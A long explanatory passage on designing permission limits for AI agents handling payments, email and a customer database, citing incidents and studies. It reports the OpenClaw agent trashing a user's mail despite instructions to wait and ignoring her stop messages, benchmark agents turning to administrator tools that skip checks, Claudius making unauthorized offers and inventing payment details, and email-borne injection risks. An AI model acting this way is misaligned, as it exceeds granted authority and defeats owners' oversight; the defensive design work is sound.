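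American Express plans to cover charges caused by agent error. ABC Money reports that the cover would apply only to registered agents that send the company the customer's authenticated instructions, and might not apply to instructions with subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice". American Express has not yet published the full terms.

### New payees

These rules are a strong reason to be stricter about whom an agent pays than about how much. If the shop overpays its regular lamp supplier by $300, it can ask for a credit on the next invoice, but if the agent pays $300 to a stranger, the bank probably owes the shop nothing and the recipient may not answer. Mondaq recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant is unusual, the amount is atypical or the payment method is new. PYMNTS describes the Legal Context Protocol, a system that holds high-value or unfamiliar purchases until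 a person approves them.

The usual way to enforce this is an allow-list of payees the company has approved. The agent should not have permission to edit the list, since an agent that can add a payee can pay anyone. It can prepare a new supplier's details for an employee to check and enter. An employee should also check and enter any new bank details for an existing supplier, because the money would go to an account the company has never paid.

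Adding a payee can also raise total spending even if the limit for each payee stays the same. If the agent may pay each of five suppliers $500 a month, it can spend $2,500 a month in total, and adding a sixth supplier raises that to $3,000. The payment company Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on total spending or on the number of payments whenever a customer adds a payee to an agent's mandate. Swapping one payee for another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

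### Ten authorized purchases

Thoughtworks objects that payment systems verify each transaction separately, while a company has to govern the combined commitments those transactions create. Ten individually permitted purchases may leave the company dependent on one supplier, spread sensitive data across several services or create overlapping contracts, even though nobody chose these outcomes.

Suppose the shop's agent may spend $200 per purchase and $2,000 a month on software. It takes out ten subscriptions at $190 a month each. Each purchase is within the $200 cap, and the first month's total of $1,900 is within the monthly cap. If each subscription has a minimum term of one year, the shop has committed to spending $22,800.

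Counting the whole commitment toward the caps in this example, instead of only the first payment, would answer part of the objection. One subscription would then count as $2,280, so the first of the ten would already need approval. The purchase tool would need to receive the length of the contract, which the agent may have misread in the seller's terms. An allow-list would also help, since the agent would need approval for each supplier it had not used before.

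An allow-list worsens the shop's dependence on its existing suppliers by steering purchases towards them. After a year of small orders, none of which looked wrong on its own, the shop may find that it cannot easily replace one of these suppliers. EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework in which merchants, issuers and other participants could share a record of what the buyer authorized, including cumulative budgets. This would help them enforce a spending limit across many purchases, but it would not show whether the shop depends too much on one supplier.

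Thoughtworks recommends extra checks for new suppliers, long contracts, sensitive data and unusual changes in buying patterns. It rejects requiring approval for every purchase, because that would defeat the purpose of using an agent. It also suggests starting with small purchases of metered services, such as computing or data, within a fixed budget. This approach seems right, but somebody must also look at the purchases together. The shop could have the employee responsible for the budget read a monthly list of spending, contract terms and data shared, grouped by supplier, and let that employee remove suppliers from the agent's list.

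## An inbox agent that deleted mail

Most payment limits set a threshold amount, which doesn't work for email because an email has no amount. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an OpenClaw agent to check with her before it changed anything in her inbox, but it started clearing the inbox anyway. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model act through its owner's computer and accounts. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

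Yue described the incident on X, and Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog. She was running OpenClaw on her Mac mini and giving it instructions by chat. She asked it to look at one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a screenshot of the chat, the agent searches for messages in batches of up to 20, then announces a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that is not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

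Some retellings exaggerate the damage. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who told an industry fair that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later wrote to Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". A model's description of its own actions is less reliable than a log, but this one is consistent with the commands in the screenshot, which refer to trashing mail.

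### Why the instruction failed

Yue blames compaction, in which the program replaces older text with a shorter version when the model's context window fills up. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and it has to hold the chat, the results of tool calls and every email the agent reads. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards detail. Yue says that compaction lost her instruction to wait, which was part of the chat.

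She had tried the same instruction for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked. That trial could not expose the fault because the toy inbox never triggered compaction. A shop that tests its complaints agent on fifty short emails has the same gap in its testing, and should add at least one run long enough to force a compaction.

The agent's explanation was different. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. But her question repeated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the model's context while it was trashing mail. Yue's explanation is more plausible, though it is her own diagnosis and not the result of an investigation.

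The agent then wrote the rule into MEMORY.md, a file that survives compaction. That should stop the program from losing the rule, but the model can still break it, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Shang and colleagues' tests even though the rules were in its prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites Yue's case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

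OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes an approval gate outside the model, on the computer where the commands run. The owner lists permitted commands and can restrict their arguments, and OpenClaw requires approval for anything else. An owner could let the agent search an inbox freely but require approval for every command that moves or deletes a message. Each approval covers one exact command, and OpenClaw rejects the run if the command changes afterwards. An approval gate for email also needs to reject changes made after approval, or the agent could change the recipient after an employee has approved the text.

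By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval unless the owner tightens the settings. The documentation describing this default was written after the incident, so Yue's version may have differed. When OpenClaw does ask, it shows the approver a technical command, and someone who does not program may not recognise that it empties an inbox.

Yue's failure to stop the agent was a separate problem. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw already treated a plain "stop" as a command. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which are almost exactly what Yue had typed. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might not work as a command.

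Someone should be able to revoke the agent's access to the mailbox from a phone, much as a company can cancel a virtual card. Revocation works whether or not the model reads or follows a message, so stopping the agent wouldn't depend on a frightened employee finding the right phrase.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Whether a company can undo an action depends on who can do it, and for how long. Email actions fall into four degrees:

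| Degree | Email action | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can undo it | Archiving | The agent needs a record of which messages it moved |
| A person can undo it within a time limit | Moving to trash | Somebody has to notice before the mail system empties the trash |
| Only the recipient can help undo it | Internal email; most external email | The recipient has to agree to delete or disregard it |
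| Nobody can undo it | Permanent deletion; a mailing to a whole list | A backup may restore deleted mail, but nothing brings back a mailing |

Archiving only removes a message from the inbox, so the agent can put it back. But after a bulk operation, nobody can tell the 300 messages the agent archived from the thousands the owner had archived earlier, unless the software kept a list.

Gmail keeps trashed mail for 30 days, according to Lindy, which sells an AI assistant. Clean Email's *How To Recover Deleted Emails* explains that Outlook users can restore messages from the Deleted Items folder. So Yue could probably have recovered her mail. But if a shop's agent trashes a complaint in Gmail on March 1 and the customer asks about it on April 5, the 30 days will have passed and the email will be gone.

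Permanent deletion skips the trash. The Gmail documentation reproduced in Apidog's *Gmail API* warns that permanent deletion "cannot be undone" and recommends moving mail to the trash instead. A complaints agent never needs to delete mail permanently.

For sent email, the degree depends on the relationship and what the message contains. A colleague who receives the wrong file will usually delete it when asked. A customer may overlook a wrong delivery date but has less reason to overlook a promised $600 refund for a $60 lamp. If the email contained another customer's address, the recipient can delete it but has already read the address, so that email belongs in the last row.

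A mailing to a whole list belongs there too, because a company cannot negotiate with 4,000 recipients, though it can send a correction. Another OpenClaw user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, had a smaller version of this problem when he connected the program to iMessage. It sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and random contacts, according to Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*. Yue's agent also handled hundreds of messages, but it moved them to a trash folder rather than sending them to people.

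### What mail permissions can separate

A program accesses a mailbox through permissions that the owner or an administrator grants. The mail provider enforces these permissions outside the model. For the draft tier, a company would want a permission that lets the agent write drafts but not send them.

Gmail has no permission that allows an agent to write drafts but not send them. Despite its name, `gmail.compose` also allows sending, and *Google Workspace · OAuth*, a list of Google's permissions, describes it as "Create and manage drafts, and send email." A table from Nylas, a company that connects software to mailboxes, lists both `gmail.compose` and the broader `gmail.modify` as sufficient for sending. Even a narrower permission for Gmail add-ons lets them "manage drafts and send emails" while somebody is using the add-on.

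The `gmail.send` permission, which only allows sending, is in one respect safer than `gmail.compose`. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists `gmail.compose` as restricted, but not `gmail.send`. A developer who picks "compose" as the cautious option gets access to drafts as well as the power to send.

Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs access Outlook mailboxes, does separate sending mail from editing it. According to an independent directory of Microsoft's permissions, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* allows a program to create, read, update and delete mail, but "Does not include permission to send mail." Sending requires another permission, *Mail.Send*, so an agent without it can write drafts but not send them.

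| Power | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Send only | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Write drafts but not send | None | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also reads and deletes |
| Trash messages | `gmail.modify`, which also sends | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Delete permanently | Full access (`https://mail.google.com/`) | No separate permission; `Mail.ReadWrite` covers deletion |

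A shop using Gmail can prevent an agent from permanently deleting mail by refusing it full access, but it cannot let the agent write drafts without also letting it send. With Microsoft, the shop can rule out sending, but an agent that can write drafts can also read and delete everything in the mailbox. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a request on Microsoft's forum, the user poiuytrez (2021) complained that a program needs full read and write permission just to create a message. Giving the agent its own mailbox, containing only complaints, limits what it can read and delete.

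Microsoft has a further permission, *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, for changing messages that are not drafts. Thomas Mechelke, who works on Exchange at Microsoft, says it is partly meant to signal that a program does something sensitive enough to need careful review. A complaints agent should not have it, because the customer's original email is the shop's evidence of what the customer asked for.

None of these permissions limits the recipient, the number of messages or the text. A mail administrator can add some limits on the server, for example by blocking an account from sending to addresses outside the company. The other limits require software between the agent and the mailbox.

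### Building a draft-only tool for Gmail

A shop that uses Gmail has to build its own separation between drafting and sending. It usually does this with a small mail service that holds the Gmail credential and gives the agent two functions, one to read a complaint and one to save a draft. The service can send mail, but it gives the agent no function for sending. An employee opens the draft in Gmail and sends it.

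As with the refund cap, the agent must not be able to reach the credential. Yue's agent ran commands on her computer, including a command-line program for Gmail. Leaving "send" out of such an agent's list of tools achieves little, because it could still send mail through that program. The mail service should run on another machine, or at least under an account whose files the agent cannot read.

The agent can also work without write access to Gmail. It can save its proposed reply in the shop's helpdesk software, and an employee copies the text into a message. Copying takes a few seconds per reply, which is tolerable for ten replies a day but tiresome for 200. It also lets the employee check the address before sending.

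### Rules by recipient and content

The four outcomes from the lamp example apply to email once the shop has sorted messages by recipient and content. A reasonable starting point is:

| Content | Colleague | Known customer | New address | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Autonomous | Autonomous | Review | Draft |
| Price | Autonomous | Autonomous if copied from the catalogue, otherwise review | Review | Draft |
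| Promise | Autonomous | Review | Review | Draft |
| Legal statement | Review | Draft | Draft | Draft |
| Attachment | Review | Review | Draft | Draft |

If a message contains two kinds of content, the stricter rule applies. For example, an email that acknowledges a complaint and admits the shop was at fault counts as a legal statement.

A known customer is one whose email address matches the order under discussion. Code should take the address from the order database, never from the text of an email. New addresses need review because they can belong to either strangers or honest customers writing from a second account. If the shop wants to acknowledge their emails instantly, it can send an automatic reply with fixed text, without using an agent.

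Internal mailing lists, such as all staff, also count as lists. The mail tool should accept one recipient per message, with no cc or bcc, and count the messages it sends. Without the count, an agent allowed to write to any single customer could email the whole list one customer at a time. A complaints agent that normally sends 20 replies an hour might stop at 40 until someone has checked its messages. That limit would have stopped Boyd's run of 500 messages at 40.

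Rules about content are harder to enforce. "We have your photo and will refund you tomorrow" looks like an acknowledgement, but it promises a refund. Asking the agent to label its own messages doesn't solve this, because a model that overlooks the promise will also choose the wrong label. The shop can use templates for the autonomous tier. The agent picks a template and supplies an order number, and the mail tool fills in the product, price or delivery date from the database. An employee has already approved the wording, so code only has to check the fields. Anything in the agent's own words goes to review. Templated replies will sound stiffer. The shop can add a template whenever reviewers keep approving the same message.

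A price the agent quotes may also commit the shop. If the agent offers one customer a $60 lamp for $45, the shop may have to honour the offer or lose the customer, so a discount should go to review even when the list price would not. Legal statements belong in the draft tier because the employee who sends one should have read every word. Attachments need review because the file name may reveal little about the customer data inside. A file that the shop's own system generates, such as a return label for the customer's order, could move to the autonomous tier later.

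### Confirmations in OpenAI's agents

OpenAI faced the same choices when it released Operator, a consumer agent that used websites through its own browser, in January 2025. It trained the model to ask for confirmation before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email. On email sites, it added a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise and paused the agent if the user left the page or became inactive. It also trained Operator to decline some tasks, including bank transactions. OpenAI kept all three measures in ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator later that year.

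The three measures differ in what enforces them. A trained habit of asking is more durable than Yue's instruction because compaction can remove text from the context without affecting training. However, the model must still recognise when to ask. Watch mode doesn't depend on that recognition because software outside the model pauses the session. The refusals resemble the withheld tier, but a model that declines bank transfers could still attempt one by mistake, while an agent with no access to the bank could not.

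Watch mode suits somebody who sends a few emails through an agent. A shop would save little work if an employee had to watch every reply. Confirmations alone won't always stop unwanted actions, because people often approve actions they never asked for.

### Delayed sending

A company can make an agent's emails temporarily reversible by delaying them. When the agent calls the send tool, the tool puts the message in a queue and releases it after, say, 30 minutes. Until then, an employee can delete it. Gmail's Undo Send works the same way but waits at most 30 seconds, which is long enough to catch a typo but too short to supervise an agent.

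Delaying a message moves it up the scale, because a person who acts in time can cancel it without the recipient's help. Unlike a message in the review tier, a delayed one goes out if nobody acts. Delay therefore suits messages that are nearly always right, such as template replies to known customers. A promise of compensation should wait for approval, however long that takes.

Suppose the shop's agent sends 200 replies over a ten-hour day, or 20 an hour. With a 30-minute delay, about ten messages are usually waiting, and an employee can skim their subject lines between other jobs. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and writes 500 messages in five minutes, all 500 are still in the queue. An alarm set at 30 waiting messages would go off early, and the employee could empty the queue with one command.

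The delay should count only hours when somebody is at work. A message written at 2 am with a 30-minute delay would otherwise leave at 2:30, before anyone had seen it, so the queue should hold it until the morning. The tool also has to check for new messages from the customer before it sends anything. If the customer has since written that the lamp works after all, the waiting reply about a refund is out of date, and the tool should return it to the agent.

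The stop control has to cover the mail queue as well as the agent. If the mail service runs on another machine, messages already in the queue will still go out on schedule after an employee kills the agent's processes, as Yue did.

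## An agent in the customer database

Several limits on payments and email depend on the customer database. The refund tool takes the amount from the order, and the mail tool writes only to the address on the order. An agent that can edit those records can therefore loosen its own limits. If a message asks the agent to change a customer's email address to the sender's, and the agent does so, the sender becomes a known customer and starts receiving replies without review.

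Salesforce sells one of the most widely used CRM systems, along with Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work in it.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can access the database through its own account or with the permissions of the person it is helping, and Agentforce supports both. Salesforce (2025) explains in its implementation guide that an agent for employees runs with the rights of whoever is logged in, while a customer-service agent has its own user account, with a profile and a role. In Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*, a manager and an employee use the same agent, and each sees only the data their own role permits. According to a reply to VETHAPRASATH M on Salesforce's community forum, which account the agent uses depends on the channel. Email and public chat have no logged-in Salesforce user, so a complaints agent that answers email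 needs its own account.

An agent can have too much access whether it uses an employee's permissions or its own account. Glean, which sells workplace agents, warns that an agent may inherit all of an executive's access when its task needs only a small part of it. In *Copilot Agent with Salesforce*, a post on Microsoft's forum, a developer describes connecting an agent to a Salesforce test database through an account with administrator rights. Anyone who used the agent could then retrieve all the data, whatever their own permissions.

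ServiceNow, which sells software for handling support requests, lets an agent take on a person's identity at run time with only some of that person's roles, according to its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*. This limit does not apply to an agent with a fixed account, so a company has to keep that account's roles narrow from the start.

### Objects, operations, fields and records

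Salesforce limits an account in four ways:

| Limit | What it controls | Setting for the complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The kinds of record it can use | Contacts, orders and cases (support requests) |
| Operation | Whether it can read, create, edit or delete them | Read all three; create cases |
| Field | Which parts of a record it can use | Name, product, price, delivery date |
| Record | Which contacts, orders or cases it can open | Those of the customer who wrote |

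Salesforce creates the agent's account with little access, and the company adds the permissions the agent needs. But by default, the agent can edit contacts as well as read them. A complaints agent has no reason to edit contacts, so the shop should find out whether it can remove that permission.

The guide's worked example gives an agent more access than it needs. Makana, a fictional maker of medical devices, wants the first version of its agent only to look up, summarize and create cases, but the instructions include permission to edit every case. They also assign the agent the role of CEO, the highest in the company, which gives it access to all records that have sharing settings. A note beside this step advises readers to choose their own agent's role by least privilege, but anyone who follows the steps and skips the note ends up with an agent that can see the same records as the CEO.

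The example also removes customer verification to make the agent easier to build and test. Salesforce's standard actions return cases only to a verified customer. Makana replaces them with versions that lack this check, and its agent finds the customer by the email address entered in a form. Anyone who knows a customer's email address could presumably ask about that customer's cases. Salesforce calls verification a best practice and explains how to restore it. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* says that private actions, such as updating account details, need a login, but public ones, such as explaining a company policy, do not. An administrator at the company using the agent has to sort the actions into these two groups and set up the login.

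For a complaints agent, verifying the customer matters more than the agent's role. Any customer may write in, so the role must let the agent open every customer's record. The lookup tool therefore has to limit the agent to one customer, and it should receive the verified customer's ID from the program around the model. An email address is a poor substitute because two contacts can share one. In that case Makana's lookup returns the older record, so a couple with a joint address would always get the account of whoever registered first.

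The company also has to check the automated sequences, called flows, that carry out many of an agent's actions. An administrator can set a flow to run with access to all data, even if the agent's own account has limited access. The agent can then read or change almost anything through the flow.

### Exports, merges and other risky changes

A complaints agent never needs the whole customer table, so the shop should give it no export function and have the lookup tool return one customer at a time. The shop should also cap daily lookups. An agent that answers 200 emails a day needs about 200 records, so a cap of 300 would leave room for repeat lookups and stop a looping agent long before it opens 4,000. The agent's credential should have narrow permissions and expire quickly. In 2025, thieves stole the access tokens of a product that many companies had connected to their CRM, and the tokens'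 broad, long-lived permissions let them copy customer data.

Merging turns two records into one, which is useful when a customer has registered twice. But if the agent merges the records of a father and son with the same name and address, their orders and complaints end up in one history. The shop can separate them reliably only if it kept a copy of both records. Merges therefore belong in the review tier, with both records side by side on the approval screen.

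Changes to contact or bank details are small but have large consequences, because the next reply or refund goes to the new address or account. For a new email address, the tool can send a link to the old address and make the change only after the customer clicks it. Customers who have lost access to the old address need an employee to make the change. New bank details belong in the draft tier, as they do for suppliers.

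If the agent misreads a policy and marks every customer who has ever returned an item as "do not refund", it may damage hundreds of accounts before anyone complains. The edit tool should change one record per call and stop after a few in each run. For a larger correction, the agent can prepare a list of old and new values, and an employee can check a sample and run the update. The shop can use the old values to undo the update, though this is harder once other staff have edited the same records.

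A free-text note can lead the shop to give away goods without approval, even though writing the note moves no money. Suppose a customer writes that an employee promised free replacement bulbs for life, and the agent records "Customer is entitled to free bulbs." Six months later another employee, or another agent, reads the note and sends the bulbs, assuming that somebody had approved them when nobody had. The shop can give customers' claims their own field, labelled as claims and linked to the original email. It should also ensure that no payment or shipping tool accepts a note as proof of approval. The agent can then keep writing notes on its own.

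### What the model may read and send

A company needs separate rules for what the model may read and what may go into an email. For the complaints agent, they could look like this:

| Data | May the model read it? | May it enter an email? |
|---|---|---|
| Product, price, delivery date | Yes | Yes, to the customer on the order |
| Earlier complaints | Yes | After review |
| Staff notes | Only notes about the order | No |
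| Postal address | No | Filled in by a template |
| Card number | No | Last four digits, filled in by a template |
| Date of birth | No | No |

The program around the model can enforce the rules in the middle column by withholding fields from the model. For example, Makana's contact lookup returns only an ID, an email address, and a first and last name. Templates enforce the rules in the last column. In free text, the mail tool can search for an exact card number, but it would probably miss a sentence that alludes to a customer's illness without naming it.

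Masking is an alternative when the model must handle data without seeing it. Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking* describes software that finds sensitive details in a prompt and replaces them with placeholders, so that the name Jim becomes a numbered "person". Härtfelder's article *Salesforce*, on the German site heise, presents the removal of personal data as part of the company's security architecture for agents. However, Salesforce states in its own documentation that this masking is switched off for agents because it often hides details they need to do their jobs. For example, an agent that sees only placeholders cannot notice that a parcel went to 14 Elm Road instead of 41.

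Salesforce points to other protections, including a contract under which the model's provider does not keep the data. The contract limits what the provider can do with a date of birth but does not keep it out of a reply to the wrong customer. A shop that builds on Agentforce should therefore remove unneeded fields itself. A shop that writes its own agent could use Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API*, which covers selected personal and card data in prompts sent through that interface.

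Relying on the model's discretion is a weak substitute for removing confidential fields from the records an agent can read. In 2025, Salesforce researchers tested agents in a simulated CRM with a benchmark called CRMArena-Pro. The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless their prompts asked for it, and such prompts often made them worse at their tasks. Those models are now old, but removing a field protects it however discreet the model is.

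### Reading records, reading email and sending

If an agent can read private customer records, read outside email and send replies, an email can lead it to send a customer's data to a stranger, even though each permission seems reasonable alone. This cannot happen if the agent has no access to private records or no way to send anything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) adopts an existing guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, which forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something in the same session.

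Taken literally, the rule would forbid the complaints agent, which has to read a customer's email, open an order and send a reply. One solution is to divide the work between two agents. The first agent reads the email but has no access to the database or outgoing mail. It returns an order number and one of twelve complaint types. Code rejects anything else and checks that the order belongs to the sender. The second agent opens the order and chooses a reply template without seeing the email.

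This split works because only a number and a category pass between the agents. It also makes the service more rigid, since a complaint that fits none of the twelve types has to go to an employee. If the first agent instead wrote a summary in its own words, it could pass the sender's instructions on to the second agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likens such instructions between agents to the "confused deputy" attack known from Android phones, in which an app with few permissions gets one with more permissions to act for it.

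The CRM can connect agents meant to be separate. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a check that a company can make before it switches any agents on. The company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read. Two agents that exchange messages get arrows in both directions, because even a reply can influence the agent that asked. The company keeps the arrows whose potential impact exceeds a threshold it has chosen, then counts the permissions of every agent reachable along them.

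Suppose the complaints agent writes notes on customer records, and a separate accounts agent reads those notes before it issues credits. The complaints agent may then have some influence over credits, even though it has no tool for issuing them. Parisel treats this as a warning about the configuration, not as evidence that anything has gone wrong. The shop could hide free-text notes from the accounts agent.

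Starting a new session does not necessarily help either, because the same problem returns once the agent reads outside text and private records again. Under the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, a session that has read sensitive data keeps that label even after the agent loses access, because the data is still in the model's context. Sub-agents inherit the label. For legitimate work that needs all three, Parkinson and colleagues suggest either an exception that the owner approves each time or a trusted step that cleans the data before handing it to a separate session. Handing over only the order number and complaint type is a simple version of that step.

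### Agents that choose a stronger tool than they need

The dangers discussed so far come from what an agent could do with its permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often agents use more power than a task requires when nobody is trying to mislead them.

The study used 544 scenarios in eight fields, including business and databases. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip a check. Two AI models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked. The broad tools worked at once. An agent failed the scenario if it used a broad tool within five turns while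 it still had a narrow one left to try.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The range was wide, as these results for two fields relevant to a CRM show:

| Model | Business tasks | Database tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.2% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 66.3% |

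In one scenario, a small model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error message that the service was briefly unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The model switched to an administrator's tool that skipped all the enrolment checks. A CRM agent might do the same if a normal edit failed and it had a tool that bypassed the validation rules.

Tool errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The test is weak evidence of how often agents overreach when their tools work, because every narrow tool failed at first and no broad one ever did. It is also strict, since an agent failed if it used a broad tool even after trying two of the three narrow ones. For a shop, the results are most relevant when the CRM keeps timing out.

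Yang and colleagues found that existing safety training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, did not reliably reduce failures. It lowered one model's failure rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry before using a stronger one helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

The third remedy was to train models on similar scenarios. The models first learned from examples of careful tool choice. Further training then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised them for turning to a broad one too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its results on general tests changed little. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the training scenarios had the same design as the test, including the temporary errors.

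A simpler remedy is for the shop to give the complaints agent no administrator's version of any tool. The narrow tools could complete every task in the study, so removing the broad ones would have prevented all of these failures. The shop should also have the program retry a failed call a few times before it reports an error to the model. If the CRM stays down, an employee can handle the email later.

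### Putting a price on permissions

Removing tools is harder for a general assistant whose tasks change from hour to hour. For these agents, Parkinson and colleagues propose including permissions in the agent's planning. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires, and while it lasts it uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before it chooses, and it can return a permission early to save budget.

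In one example, permission to read uses 1 unit of budget a minute, permission to write uses 3 and permission to administer uses 9. These rates rise as the session approaches the forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change something. The software multiplies the rate by 1.5 when one of the three is present and by 3 when two are. It refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget remains. Repeated requests also raise the rate.

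The paper's example is a coding assistant that has to repair a program. If it borrows permission to read and write for 20 minutes, it is charged 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. If it borrows permission only to read for 6 minutes at 1.5 units a minute, and then to read and write for another 6 at 14 units a minute, it is charged 93. It can also change the code for only 6 minutes instead of 20.

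These numbers come from a small simulation with prices the authors picked for illustration. Nobody yet knows whether models would respond to such prices. A model might ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. The authors propose testing this by running agents on the scenarios of Yang and colleagues with and without visible prices, and with and without an enforced budget.

Separate software would enforce the budget and the forbidden combination even if the model ignored the prices. But, as with AgentCore's gateway, an agent can bypass that software, in this case by using a credential the software did not issue. The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much harm it does in that time. An agent needs only seconds to email a customer's address to a stranger. The paper recommends forbidding actions that nobody can undo, or requiring approval each time.

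A complaints agent does the same few jobs every day, so fixed permissions suit it better than a budget. The shop could still adopt the proposal's regular review of the log. The owner would consider removing any permission the agent has not used for a month, and making an extra permission permanent if employees keep granting it. Frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe to leave on.

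## Project Vend, a shop run by an agent

The complaints agent does a few fixed jobs in a shop that people run. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave a Claude model a whole shop to run and told it to make a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which the shop lost money over about a month in spring 2025.

### The first phase

The shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices directly at the checkout and talk on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also had an email tool for ordering from wholesalers and for hiring Andon Labs' staff to restock the fridge. The tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling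 the model, so a bad order could not reach an outside company.

Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value and attributed the steepest drop to metal cubes. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a large number and sold them at a loss because it quoted prices without doing any research.

Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes, and it let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius accepted the point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had invented.

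Some of the poor results came from things Claudius failed to do, which limits on an agent's authority can't prevent. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind and missed the chance to earn the $85 difference.

### Promises without authority

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines run by agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. One agent, on Claude Sonnet 4, started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits and the agent accepted $1,000 of the new credit as payment, which left him with $49,000 in credit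 without paying any money.

After somebody asked whether the shop could afford the happy hour, the agent estimated that filling the orders would cost $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders, so the shop never incurred the loss.

Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes other commitments from the second phase. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent that managed it were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, $260 in total, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

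### What an $80 cap would have stopped

In a later version of the experiment, the agent could place orders of up to $80 by itself. If every action in the earlier shops had been subject to the same per-action cap, the results would have been mixed:

| Loss or commitment | Would an $80 cap stop it? | Limit that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| 25% off a snack | No | Minimum price, cumulative cap on discounts |
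| Metal cubes sold below cost | It might hold the bulk purchase, but not the sales | Minimum price |
| Invented Venmo account | No, the message contains no amount | Payment details from a template |
| $50 of credit for $1 | Only if the customer buys many at once | Minimum price, cumulative cap on credit |
| Cybertruck for $1 | Only if the cap applies to the cost | Minimum price |
| Onion contract for $260 | Yes, but not one for 100 pounds at $65 | No authority to sign contracts |
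| Job at $10 an hour | No, if the cap applies to the hourly rate | No authority to hire |

A cap on the sale price would not block the Cybertruck sale, because the price is only $1, while the loss is the cost of the car minus $1. To limit concessions, a company needs software that calculates how much the company gives away in each sale, and that calculation requires the cost of the goods.

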